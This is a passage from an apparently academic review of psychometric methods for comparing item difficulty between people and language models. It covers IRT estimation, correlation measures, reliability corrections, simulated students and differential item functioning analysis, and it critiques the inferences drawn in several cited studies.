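With 40 simulated students, the typical error in estimated discrimination was larger than the range of true values. Özdemir also mentions an earlier study in which a 20-item 2PL test needed 500 respondents to meet the study's accuracy criteria. Özdemir's simulated students were independent draws from a normal distribution, so 200 related language models would probably give less accurate estimates than 200 of these students.

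### Clusters of similar models

Suppose 6 of 12 models derive from one base model that never learned some fact. An item on that fact looks moderately hard because half the models fail it, even if it is easy for every other family. The estimate mostly reflects how many descendants of that base model are in the sample.

Gaps between clusters also make difficulty hard to estimate. If six models have ability −3 and six have ability 3, the most likely result for an item of difficulty −1 is that all the weak models fail and all the strong ones pass. This happens 42% of the time, and it is equally likely for an item of difficulty 1. Two items two logits apart can therefore produce exactly the same data, because no model has an ability near either of them.

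Many estimation methods also assume that abilities follow a normal distribution. There is no particular reason to expect this of a collection of small open models and large commercial ones, or of many human samples. Lee (2026), in *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?*, fitted 504 human datasets twice, once with a normal distribution and once with a flexible one estimated from the answers. The flexible fits included skewed, heavy-tailed and occasionally multi-peaked distributions. Switching to the flexible distribution usually changed reliability little when the item estimates were held fixed, but changed it more in some datasets when everything was refitted. The item estimates and the respondents' scores did not shift together, so estimated difficulties can change even when scores are stable.

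Assuming the wrong ability distribution does less damage if only the order of the items matters. In a Rasch model fitted to a complete response matrix, a wrong assumption can change the distances between item difficulties but not their order. This is because an item's own answers affect its estimated difficulty only through the number of respondents who got it right, and an item with fewer correct answers gets a higher difficulty under any assumed distribution.

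In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue against measuring difficulty by average failure rate, because it ignores how capable the failing models are. This is a good objection when different models answered different items. But when every model answered every item, the Rasch model ranks the items exactly as the failure rate does, and IRT adds only distances in logits and standard errors.

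### Estimation methods

The most direct approach, *joint maximum likelihood*, estimates abilities and difficulties together, alternating between the two until neither changes. Statisticians distrust it because each new respondent adds another ability to estimate, so the item estimates can stay biased however many respondents there are. Briggs, in *Item Parameter Estimation via MMLE/EM*, lists inflated discriminations among the consequences. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), an audit of a 14,042-item test of general knowledge, rejects joint estimation for this reason.

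The objection matters little for Rasch difficulties on a test that long. The usual approximation is that joint estimation stretches the distances between difficulties by a factor of *k*/(*k* − 1) for *k* items. That doubles the distances on a two-item test and adds 5% on a 20-item test, but adds less than 0.01% on a test of 14,042 items. Having few respondents is a much bigger problem on the longest test than this bias.

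*Marginal maximum likelihood* treats individual abilities as draws from a population, usually a normal one, and averages over the possible abilities instead of estimating each respondent's. The standard algorithm uses the current item parameters to calculate how probable each ability is for each respondent, then re-estimates the item parameters with those probabilities as weights. It repeats these two steps. The method's weaknesses are its reliance on an assumed population and, for the 2PL and 3PL models, the runaway parameters described above. For the Rasch model, *conditional maximum likelihood* compares only respondents with the same total score, so it needs no ability distribution. *Bayesian Prior Choice in IRT Estimation Using MCMC and Variational Bayes* describes it as the most widely used method for the 1PL model. It is worth using more often with clustered language models.

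*Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) draws thousands of sets of parameter values in proportion to their probability, given the answers and the priors. The spread of the draws shows how uncertain each difficulty is. The method is slow when there are many items, and the draws are misleading if the chain has not explored the whole distribution. Sun and colleagues used MCMC to fit the 1PL model to 12 models on each of their non-agentic benchmarks. They checked whether separate chains agreed, how many effectively independent draws they had, and whether the sampler had broken down anywhere. All their benchmarks passed, which shows that the computation worked but not that 12 models were enough, since the difficulties could still be very uncertain.

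*Variational inference* replaces the sampling with optimisation. It takes a simple family of distributions, often independent normals, and finds the member closest to the true posterior. This is fast enough for very large matrices, and *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* used it for about 14 million answers from 1,000 models. The simple family usually makes the estimates look more certain than they are. This is a serious problem when each question has only 12 answers, but matters little when it has 1,000, because that much data outweighs the prior.

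*Neural estimators* train a network to produce the parameters. In Zhou and colleagues' version, one network receives a code identifying the language model and outputs its ability. A second receives a code identifying the item, but not the question's text, and outputs difficulty, discrimination, a guessing floor and a ceiling. The four-parameter formula turns these outputs into a probability of success, and training adjusts both networks to predict the observed answers.

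Zhou and colleagues report that their estimator predicted 80.0% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 72.1% for the best traditional method. They also split the test data in two and used the estimator to rank the 12 models on each half. The two rankings agreed perfectly, giving a Kendall correlation of 1. Maximum likelihood and MCMC each gave 0.97, which means their two rankings disagreed on one of the 66 pairs of models.

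Neither result shows that the difficulties are right. Zhou and colleagues had only 12 language models' answers from which to estimate four parameters per item. When they retrained on random subsets of the items, the difficulties correlated with those from the full set at 0.90 for 30% of the items, 0.74 for half and 0.95 for 70%. The same 12 models were used each time, so a correlation as low as 0.74 suggests that the difficulties depend on the training run as well as on the models' answers.

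Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) used simulation in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* because the true item difficulties of real benchmarks are unknown. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and generated artificial response matrices under three common IRT models. Across 18,000 conditions, they compared marginal maximum likelihood, MCMC, variational inference and a pseudo-Siamese neural estimator like Zhou and colleagues'. They checked whether each estimator was computationally feasible and how reliable its model rankings, predicted scores and item characteristics were. The classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks, while the scalable ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or the models' abilities were not normally distributed.

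Calibrating 40,000 items on a dozen models is difficult because the methods that can handle that many items do poorly with so few models. If anything, the simulations overstate how well IRT works, since their artificial answers are generated from an IRT model and satisfy its assumptions, while real answers may not. The number of items is less of a problem in comparisons with people, because the usable human datasets have hundreds of items or a few thousand, which classical methods should usually be able to handle. Dhar and colleagues needed less than one hour of processor time for 159 separate IRT fits with about 100 models each. With datasets this size, the main constraint is the sample of models.

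### Choosing between one, two and three parameters

With a few dozen models or fewer, the Rasch model is the sensible choice. Its assumption that all items discriminate equally is often wrong, but estimating each item's discrimination with a 2PL model from so few answers introduces a larger error. Even a much bigger sample may not justify the extra parameters. Truong and colleagues hid 20% of the answers from their 172 models, fitted the 1PL, 2PL and 3PL models to the rest, and found that the 2PL and 3PL predicted the hidden answers no better than the Rasch model. They suggest that 172 respondents were too few. Items may still differ in discrimination, even though modeling those differences did not improve predictions in this sample.

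With about 100 to several hundred models, a 2PL fit can be worthwhile if it has priors. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) split their models into two halves, fitted the 2PL to each, and took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. Without priors, these items kept only 28% of that discrimination in the second half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. The items had ranked highest partly by chance. Priors reduced the effect of chance, and the top 25 items kept 68% and 76%.

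Some of this improvement is automatic, since the same prior pulls both halves towards the same values. A very strong prior would give nearly perfect retention but no information. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most of the parameters unchanged, which suggests that the priors were not that strong. *Robustness of the performance of the optimized hierarchical two-parameter logistic IRT model* (König, Spoden and Frey, 2022) studies a hierarchical alternative for small samples, in which the data help to set the prior. The model is designed to avoid pulling estimates too far towards the average.

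The 3PL model includes a guessing floor for each item, which is the probability that a respondent much too weak for the item still answers it correctly. Estimating this floor requires data from such respondents, and a set of strong language models has few of them. When there are few models, it is safer to fix the floor at one divided by the number of answer options than to estimate it for every item.

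Analysts should use the same item response model for people and language models. Suppose 30% of equally able respondents answer a four-option item correctly. Under the Rasch model, the item's difficulty is 0.85 logits above their ability. Under a model with a guessing floor of 0.25 and a discrimination of 1, it is 2.64 logits above. An analyst who used one of these for people and the other for language models would find a large difference in difficulty even if both groups had done equally well on the item.

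### A checking routine

Before fitting, the analyst should set aside every item that all the models passed or all failed, and keep a list of them. The human results on those items belong in the final comparison, even though the items have no finite difficulty for models. Items that only one or two models passed, or only one or two failed, can stay, but their standard errors will be large.

The analyst next checks whether the difficulties stay similar when the models change, by dividing the models into two halves, calibrating the items on each half separately and correlating the two sets of difficulties. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* did this with two random groups of 500 models and got a correlation of 0.992. Its 1,000 models were only 869 distinct checkpoints and 50 combinations of family and size, so both halves must have contained closely related models. The correlation shows that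 the difficulties are stable for that population, but it is weaker evidence that they would hold for a new family. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) uses a harder test, splitting the models by developer so that all of a developer's models are on the same side.

Splitting 12 models in half leaves too few in each half to be useful, so researchers with few models leave out one at a time. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) did this with nine models and found that difficulties moved by a median of 0.08 to 0.12 logits. It then repeated the procedure on answers simulated from the fitted 1PL model, and the shifts were only about 0.03. The real shifts were 2.5 to 3.6 times as large, so the difficulties depended more on which models were included than they would if the 1PL model held. Each refit keeps eight of the nine models,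 so the shifts understate the uncertainty in the difficulties. The jackknife, a standard method for converting such shifts into a standard error, multiplies a typical shift by about 2.8 here, giving roughly 0.3 logits.

A third check is whether the fitted model can predict answers that were hidden during fitting. Truong and colleagues' Rasch model achieved an AUC of 0.85 on the answers used for fitting and 0.83 on the hidden ones. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The small drop indicates little overfitting. But hiding single answers tests predictions only for models whose other answers were used in the fit. A stricter check holds out whole models, estimates each one's ability from half the items using the difficulties already fitted to the other models, and predicts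 its answers to the other half.

Finally, the analyst refits the model without each model family in turn. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) did the equivalent for a factor analysis, dropping each of 17 developers' models in turn to see whether the same five factors reappeared. For difficulties, it helps to compare each refit with one that drops the same number of models at random, since removing any six of 30 models shifts the estimates somewhat. If an item's difficulty shifts much more when one family is removed than when random models are, it reflects that family's training, and the analyst should not present it as a general difference between people and language models.

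## Measuring how far the two difficulty orderings agree

Calibrating the items on people and on language models produces two lists of difficulties to compare. Most studies reduce the comparison to a single correlation, which can leave out a lot of information. Six items with the following difficulties illustrate this.

| Item | Difficulty for people | Difficulty for models | Rank for people | Rank for models |
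| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −1.5 | −1.4 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −0.9 | −1.0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | −0.3 | 1.6 | 3 | 6 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| F | 1.5 | −0.2 | 6 | 3 |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two lists follow a straight line when plotted against each other, and here it is 0.48. The *Spearman correlation* is the same calculation applied to the ranks. When there are no ties, it simplifies to

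$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where *n* is the number of items and *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks. Only C and F change rank, by three places each, so the squared differences add up to 18 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 108/210, or 0.49.

People and models agree almost perfectly on the difficulty of A, B, D and E, with a Spearman correlation of 1 and a Pearson correlation of 0.998 across those four items. The Spearman correlation for all six items is only 0.49 because C is much harder for models and F is much easier for them. It would also be 0.49 if the models' ranks for A to F were 2, 4, 1, 6, 3 and 5, with every item moved by one or two places and none standing out. Since the correlation is the same in both cases, researchers should publish a scatter plot of the difficulties with it.

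### Ranks or distances

The two correlations are nearly equal in this example, but they can differ widely because only Pearson's depends on the distances between difficulties. If nearly every model failed item C, its estimated difficulty might be 8 instead of 1.6. The ranks would not change, so Spearman's would stay at 0.49, but Pearson's would fall to 0.06. Extreme estimates like this are common when there are few models, which is a reason to prefer Spearman's. Pearson's has an advantage when the difficulties are estimated precisely. Swapping two neighbouring items that are 0.05 logits apart hardly changes it, but changes Spearman's as much as if they were a full logit apart.

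Laverghetta, Nighojkar and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models*, report correlations between people and language models for both proportions correct and Rasch difficulties. They asked 27 crowd workers and 240 language models, 183 of them transformers, whether one sentence implies another, with 15 questions in each of seven categories. On questions about logical connectives such as "and" and "if", the Spearman correlation between the proportions correct of people and transformers was 0.93, but the Pearson correlation between their Rasch difficulties was only 0.61. On questions about word meaning, the Spearman correlation was 0.62 and the Pearson correlation was 0.88. When everyone answers every question, a Rasch model ranks the questions in the same order as the proportions correct, so these gaps probably come from the choice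 of correlation, not from IRT.

Studies also differ in what they correlate. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compares children with models that process images and text, correlates children's Rasch difficulties with the share of runs in which a model answers correctly. It first reverses the sign of the difficulties so that a positive correlation means agreement.

### The human ceiling and the correction for unreliability

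Even difficulties estimated from two groups of people in the same population would not correlate perfectly, because every estimate contains sampling error. To find out how high the correlation can go, an analyst can split the people at random into two halves, estimate the item difficulties separately in each half, and correlate the two sets of estimates. A correlation of 0.6 between human and model difficulties indicates substantial disagreement if the two halves correlate at 0.95, but very little if they correlate at 0.65.

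This ceiling covers only the error in the human difficulties, while the models' difficulties contain error too. The *reliability* of a set of difficulties is the share of their variance that is not sampling error. It is also the correlation to expect between two independent calibrations on samples of the same size. Because the errors in the two groups are unrelated, they increase the variance of each list without increasing the covariance between them. The correlation therefore shrinks by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, and psychometricians undo this by dividing:

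$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{rel}_{\text{people}} \times \text{rel}_{\text{models}}}}$$

If the observed correlation is 0.30 and the reliabilities are 0.9 for people and 0.6 for models, the divisor is 0.73 and the corrected correlation is 0.41. The divisor is also the highest observed correlation we would expect if the true difficulties were identical.

The correlation *r* between two halves of a sample gives the reliability of half the sample. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), converts this to the reliability of the full sample, so a correlation of 0.80 implies a reliability of 0.89.

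Difficulty estimates from models are usually less reliable than those from humans. With 12 independent models, the estimated difficulty of a medium-difficulty item has a standard error of 0.58 logits. If the true difficulties have a standard deviation of 1, the reliability is 1/(1 + 0.58²), or 0.75. On a test where the models get about 90% right, the standard error is 0.96 and the reliability falls to 0.52.

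The correction is too small if closely related models end up in both halves of the model sample, because the halves then agree too well and the estimated reliability is too high. If the estimated reliability is too low, the corrected correlation is too high and can exceed 1. Researchers should therefore report the uncorrected correlation as well.

Neither the ceiling nor the correction accounts for the uncertainty that comes from the choice of items. An observed correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.26 to 0.68 with 50 items, and of about 0 to 0.81 with 15. Adding respondents hardly narrows the interval, because this uncertainty comes from which items happen to be on the test.

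### Psychometric alignment

He-Yueya and colleagues call this kind of comparison *psychometric alignment* and define it as the Pearson correlation between difficulties estimated separately for people and for language models. The models in their 2024 paper are now old, but its design, with a simulation, a human ceiling and a random baseline, is still a good template.

The simulation created differential item functioning (DIF) by swapping the true difficulties of some of the 50 items in only one of the two groups.

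| Items with DIF, out of 50 | Alignment, 200 respondents per group | Alignment, 150 respondents per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

Alignment falls as more items work differently, as expected, but with ten of the 50 items working differently the correlation is still 0.81, which would count as good agreement in most papers. The last row is odd, because reshuffling all 50 difficulties at random would give an average correlation of zero. The swaps must have kept part of the original order, so the table can't be used to convert a correlation into a number of DIF items. The shuffled pupils, with their correlation of 0.07, are a better example of complete disagreement.

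They then applied the metric to 50 items from each of three real datasets: the Eedi mathematics questions, WordBank, in which parents report which words their toddlers can say, and Duolingo answers from English speakers learning Spanish. They set the ceiling by comparing 20 further samples of people with the original sample, and the floor by generating random answers. They also asked five language models to play the people in each dataset, using three versions of the prompt.

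| Dataset | Other people | Best model playing people | Random answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eedi | 0.93 | 0.58 (Llama-8b) | 0.05 |
| WordBank | 0.97 | 0.61 (Llama-70b) | −0.09 |
| Duolingo | 0.74 | 0.43 (Llama-8b) | 0.07 |

Duolingo has a lower ceiling even though its samples contained 500 learners instead of 150. More than 87% of its answers are correct, so they provide less information about which words are hard.

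Among the role-playing models, larger ones tended to do worse, though Llama-70b on WordBank was an exception. GPT-4 reached only 0.20 on Eedi, and one set of GPT-3.5's WordBank answers varied so little that the researchers could not fit an IRT model to it. The paper's margins of error are mostly below 0.05 on Eedi and WordBank, but they leave out the uncertainty from using only 50 items. With that uncertainty included, the interval around Llama-8b's 0.58 runs from about 0.36 to 0.74, still far below 0.93.

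He-Yueya and colleagues also combined ten open models without asking them to role-play, and tested this ensemble on Eedi. They conclude that its alignment was not strong, though they plot it without giving a number in the text. Part of the shortfall is noise. The ensemble's 150 sets of answers may carry only as much information as about a dozen independent respondents, which would limit the correlation to roughly 0.8 even if the models and the pupils found exactly the same questions hard.

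Finally, they trained three models to predict individual people's answers. This improved on the best role-play prompt for WordBank, but not for Eedi or Duolingo. On WordBank, the best trained model agreed with the full sample about as well as data from 10 to 20 real children would.

### Simulated students since 2024

More recent simulations reach higher correlations, usually by telling the model what the student can and can't do. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, had ten open models simulate whole classes answering 631 NAEP mathematics questions. They described the pupils using NAEP's achievement levels, with 25% of each class "below basic", 35% "basic", 25% "proficient" and 15% "advanced". With 300 pupils in a class, the simulated proportion of pupils answering each question correctly correlated with the real proportion at up to 0.78 for a single model.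 Averaging three of the best models gave correlations of 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. These last three correlations are probably somewhat too high, since the researchers seem to have chosen the three models by their results on the same questions.

Asking the models directly what percentage of pupils would answer correctly gave correlations between −0.14 and 0.14. Acquaye and colleagues use this to argue that the models had not memorised NAEP's published statistics. This is reasonable evidence, though a model's training data could have included the questions without the statistics.

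They also conclude that models that are worse at mathematics make better simulated pupils. Gemma-2-9b, which gets 72% of the questions right when answering normally, reached correlations of 0.61 to 0.74, while Llama-3.3-70b, which gets 92% right, did relatively poorly. But Llama-3-8b and Gemma-3-27b get similar proportions right (81% and 83%), and their correlations were very different: 0.42 to 0.44 for Llama-3-8b and above 0.70 in every grade for Gemma-3-27b. The model's family therefore seems to matter at least as much as its mathematical ability.

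Simulated pupils tended to find the same questions hard as real pupils did, but they often chose different wrong answers. Their most common wrong answer matched that of real pupils on 31% to 47% of questions, depending on the model. The worst models did no better than chance, because guessing among the three wrong options of a four-option question would produce a match 33% of the time, not 25% as Acquaye and colleagues state.

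Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, tested simulated students on 15 fraction-subtraction items that 536 middle-school students had answered. They divided the subject into five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number. A profile listed which of the five skills a simulated student had mastered, so 32 profiles were possible. In one condition the researchers drew the profiles at random, and in another they drew them in the proportions estimated from the real students' answers. In a third, the model had no profile and predicted a typical student's answers.

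Without profiles, the simulated students were nearly identical. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only five different answer patterns for 536 students, compared with 133 when it had random profiles and 267 among the real students.

### Agreement in rank and in absolute difficulty

The same study also measured, in logits, how far the simulated difficulties were from the real ones. It reports the average difference, which is the overall shift, and the *root-mean-square error* (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference. The squared RMSE equals the squared shift plus the variance of the differences, so readers can calculate the error that would remain after removing the shift.

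| Model and profiles | Spearman correlation | Shift | RMSE | RMSE without the shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash (Thinking), none | 0.24 | −5.96 | 6.31 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash (Thinking), random | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash (Thinking), matched to real students | 0.90 | −0.38 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (Thinking), random | 0.70 | −0.51 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
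| Mistral Small 3.2, random | 0.74 | 2.82 | 3.38 | 1.86 |

With random profiles, Mistral Small ranked the items slightly better than DeepSeek but had three times the error. Zhou, Liu and colleagues mention a similar result from 2025, in which GPT-3.5 had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 but an RMSE of 1.90 logits for items whose difficulties ranged only from −2 to 2.

How much the shift matters depends on how the difficulties will be used. A shift of 2.82 logits means that the whole test was much harder for Mistral's students than for real students. A test developer who used those difficulties to set a pass mark would set it far too low. But linking would remove the shift, so only the last column matters when comparing which items are hard for people and models. In the Gemini rows, matching the profiles to the real students cut the RMSE from 1.30 to 0.90, but nearly all of that came from correcting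 the overall level, and the error in the relative difficulties stayed at about 0.8 logits.

Correlations also don't measure differences in spread. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) had a language model answer 14 questionnaire items while playing different people. The model's answers were more predictable from its assigned persona than real people's answers are from their traits, so the difficulties calibrated on the model were more spread out. Two items about scanning for malware also shifted by 1.8 logits relative to the rest, which, unlike a difference in spread, lowers a correlation.

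### Models answering as themselves

Li and colleagues had 21 models answer four sets of questions as themselves and estimated Rasch difficulties from the answers. For each set, they computed the Spearman correlation between these difficulties and those from field tests on real students. They also correlated the field-test difficulties with the difficulties that the models predicted as observers.

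| Questions | Rasch difficulty from 21 models | Predicted difficulty, average of 21 models' correlations | Predicted difficulty, best model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Cambridge reading | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.56 |

In Li and colleagues' results, the difficulty models experience agrees with human difficulty about as well as the average model's predictions do, slightly better on two sets and slightly worse on SAT mathematics. Li and colleagues conclude that experienced difficulty agrees with human difficulty even less than predicted difficulty does, but it is clearly worse only when compared with the best predictor on each set. That comparison is demanding because the best predictor is chosen after seeing the results.

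The Rasch difficulties combine 21 models, so it is fairer to compare them with predictions pooled across several models. On SAT mathematics, averaging the predictions of the 14 best models raised the correlation to 0.66, compared with 0.39 for the Rasch difficulties. On the medical questions, adding other models to the best one made the predictions worse. This is some evidence that good models' predictions contain more information about what students find hard than their mistakes do.

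Li and colleagues also counted the items on which people and models differ most. They call an item saturated if 90% of the models solve it.

| Questions | Saturated, share of all items | Solved by over 90% of models, share of the hardest third for people | Failed by most models, share of the easiest third for people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical licensing | 75.6% | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge reading | 35.6% | 22.1% | 0.4% |
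| SAT reading and writing | 45.5% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 54.6% | 32.2% | 1.3% |

Many questions are hard for people and easy for models, but very few are the reverse. Much of this asymmetry arises because most of these models answer most of the questions correctly, which leaves few questions that a majority of them get wrong. A question can be much harder for models than its human difficulty would predict and still have a model pass rate of at least 50%, in which case these counts would not include it.

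*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes a similar experiment from 2024, in which Park and colleagues used models of different families and sizes as examinees on questions from a database course. The resulting difficulties correlated at 0.35 with those from real students, which is within the range that Li and colleagues found.

Säuberli and colleagues analyzed 18 models individually instead of as a population. For each model, they correlated the probability it gave to the correct option with the proportion of people who answered correctly. The correlations were highest on the intermediate (B1) Cambridge reading questions, where they ranged from 0.32 to 0.56, and generally weaker on the other Cambridge levels and on NAEP reading, history and economics. Larger models did not consistently have higher correlations.

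For the NAEP questions, Säuberli and colleagues also used the published IRT parameters to calculate how likely a pupil of average ability was to answer each item correctly. These probabilities correlated almost perfectly with real pupils' results. Their correlations with the models' probabilities were mostly low, and were significantly negative for some models on grade 4 history questions, where those models were more confident on items that pupils found harder. The researchers point out that with 18 models and many groups of items, a few significant results will occur by chance. Poor calibration of the models' confidence does not explain the weak correlations, because the researchers had tuned each model's temperature on the same answers they were comparing it with.

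### Comparisons with proxies for human difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used far more models but no human answers. They fitted a Rasch model to each of six benchmarks, using public leaderboard results from between 4,354 and 5,870 models per benchmark. They correlated the estimated difficulties with answer length, number of reasoning steps, school grade and, for one set of science questions, expert ratings.

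Most of the correlations were weak. The highest were 0.56 for answer length on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.49 for reasoning steps on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Neither pattern was consistent across benchmarks, since the correlation was −0.08 for reasoning steps on MATH and −0.28 for answer length on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. Kordi and colleagues infer that what makes a task hard for language models differs from what makes it hard for people.

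This doesn't follow unless the proxies measure human difficulty well. If a proxy has a correlation of *p* with human difficulty and *q* with model difficulty, the correlation between human and model difficulty must lie in the range

$$pq \pm \sqrt{(1 - p^2)(1 - q^2)}$$

When *p* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.1, the range is −0.92 to 0.98, which rules out almost nothing. When *p* is 0.9 and *q* is still 0.1, the range narrows to −0.34 to 0.52. A weak correlation with the proxy is then evidence of disagreement. Kordi and colleagues found that the proxies don't consistently correlate with each other either, so they can't all be good measures of human difficulty. The study does show that researchers should not use answer length or school grade to decide which questions are hard for models.

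*RIDE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares question difficulty for models with labels meant to reflect human judgement. It had 35 models answer 2,000 advanced mathematics questions, labelled on a difficulty scale from Art of Problem Solving, a community for competition mathematics. The Spearman correlation between the labels and the models' Rasch difficulties was 0.34, and it dropped to 0.28 with only the 11 Qwen-family models. The labels do not come from people's results on the questions, and language models appear to have assigned at least some of them. If so, the study is closer to a comparison between experienced and predicted difficulty, like Li and colleagues' 2025 study, than to a comparison between models and people.

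The models' plain error rate did as well as the Rasch difficulty, also with a correlation of 0.34. *RIDE* still argues for IRT, citing two questions that the same share of models solved but that received difficulties of 0.60 and 0.78. It attributes the gap to stronger models having solved the first question. But a Rasch model fitted to complete data would rate the two equally hard, so the gap more likely comes from the 400 artificial respondents that the researchers added to the data, or from the fitting procedure.

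### Low correlations without any reordering

A correlation can be low even when people and models would put the items in the same order. Saturation is one cause, because items that every model passes are tied. If the two orders are otherwise identical and a share *p* of the items are tied at the easy end, the Spearman correlation on a long test is

$$\rho = \sqrt{1 - p^3}$$

This gives 0.94 when half the items are tied, 0.76 when three quarters are, and 0.52 when nine tenths are. Saturation therefore lowers the value only a little when it is moderate, but a lot when it is extreme.

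On the medical questions, where 75.6% of the items were saturated, the formula gives 0.75. These items were not all tied, since an item could count as saturated even if two of the 21 models failed it. If the order among them were random, the correlation would be 1 − *p*³, or 0.57. The observed correlation of 0.13 is much lower than either figure, so saturation explains only part of the disagreement.

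Li and colleagues' data also suggest that the two orderings are almost unrelated. Of the third of medical questions that were hardest for people, 70% are saturated. That share would be about 76% if the orderings were unrelated, and 27% if they agreed perfectly, because all the unsaturated questions would then fall in that third. Some of the disagreement is sampling error, because a single accidental failure among 21 models can move a question a long way in the ranking.

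Coarse labels create ties on the human side. The same formula applies, with *p*³ summed over all groups of tied items. Three equal groups, such as easy, medium and hard, limit the Spearman correlation to 0.94, and an uneven split of 20%, 60% and 20% limits it to 0.88. On SAT mathematics, three equal groups combined with the observed saturation would limit it to about 0.87. The observed correlation was 0.39, so coarse labels are not the main problem either.

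*Restricted range* can have a larger effect. When the items on a test are all about equally hard, sampling error accounts for more of the variation in their estimated difficulties. Suppose each item's true difficulty is the same for people and models, and the models' estimates have a standard error of 0.58 logits. If the true difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, the expected Pearson correlation is 0.93. If the standard deviation is 0.4, the expected correlation is 0.57, even though the models have not changed.

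Correlations from different tests are hard to compare because they depend on the range of item difficulties. Li and colleagues combined Cambridge questions from four levels of English, while Säuberli and colleagues analysed each level separately, which usually narrows the range. After linking, the standard deviation of the differences between human and model difficulties is a better basis for comparison because it doesn't automatically change with the range.

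The Rasch difficulties of people and transformers correlated at only 0.08 on negation, the weakest category in the study by Laverghetta and colleagues, who suspected a restricted range. People answered more than 90% of these questions correctly, so their results varied little from one question to the next, while the models averaged 55%. With 27 people and 15 questions, the human ordering may have been mostly noise, in which case no set of models could have matched it well.

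## Finding the items that are harder for one group than the other

A DIF analysis finds items that are harder for one group by comparing people and models of equal ability, one item at a time. The analyst matches the two groups on ability, chooses anchor items, tests each item, judges whether the difference is large enough to matter, corrects for the number of tests, and repeats the analysis on a placebo group that should show no DIF. Here people are the baseline, or *reference group*, and models are the group being checked, or *focal group*.

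### Matching people and models on ability

The simplest measure of ability is the total score. The analyst sorts respondents into bands with the same or similar totals and compares people with models only within each band. IRT methods instead estimate ability together with the item parameters, which is more precise but needs more data. *Checking Equity* gives a minimum of about 500 respondents in each group for a 3PL-based test, and few studies have that many models.

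Analysts differ on whether the total should include the item they are testing. Leaving it out can create DIF where none exists, although it keeps the item from influencing the measure of ability. Suppose a test has two Rasch items of difficulty 0 that work identically for everyone, and that every model has ability 1 and every person has ability −1. If the total leaves out the first item, respondents are matched on the second item alone. Among those who got the second item right, 73% of the models and 27% of the people also got the first one right, so the first item seems to favour models. If the total includes both items, the false difference disappears, because among respondents with a total of 1, half of the models and half of the people got the first item right. The error is much smaller on a long test, where the remaining items measure ability well.

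Matching works only where the two groups' scores overlap. If every model scores above 90% and most people score below 80%, most people have no model with a similar score. The analyst can drop the respondents outside the shared range, but then the result describes only the strongest people. Including weaker models is usually better.

### Why the choice of anchors matters

Matching on the total score treats every item in the total as an anchor. If some of those items have DIF, they bias the DIF estimates for the others.

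Suppose one of six items is 1.8 logits harder for models than for people of equal ability, while the other five are equally hard for both. An analyst calibrates the items separately on each group, then puts the difficulties on one scale by setting each group's mean difficulty to zero. The one differing item raises the models' mean difficulty by 1.8/6, or 0.3 logits. After centring, that item appears only 1.5 logits harder for models, and the other five appear 0.3 logits easier for them.

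Hagquist and Andrich (2017), in *Recent advances in analysis of differential item functioning in health research*, call the 0.3-logit differences *artificial DIF*. Matching people and models on total score also produces artificial DIF. If models that scored 4 out of 6 do worse on one item than people with the same score, they must do better on the other five combined, because the totals are equal.

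Hagquist and Andrich analysed the answers of 11,068 Swedish ninth-graders to eight questions about how often they had complaints such as headaches or trouble sleeping. At first, five questions showed DIF. Among students with the same overall level of complaints, girls reported more stomach aches, headaches and low moods, and boys reported more backaches and sleeping difficulties. Hagquist and Andrich then split the question with the largest DIF, stomach ache, into one question for boys and another for girls, and refitted the model. They repeated this one question at a time. The DIF in backaches and sleeping difficulties turned out to be artificial, while irritability, which had shown no DIF at first, turned out to have it. Girls reported more of the complaint in all four questions with real DIF. Splitting these questions reduced the estimated gap between boys and girls from 0.58 to 0.36 logits.

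### When most items differ

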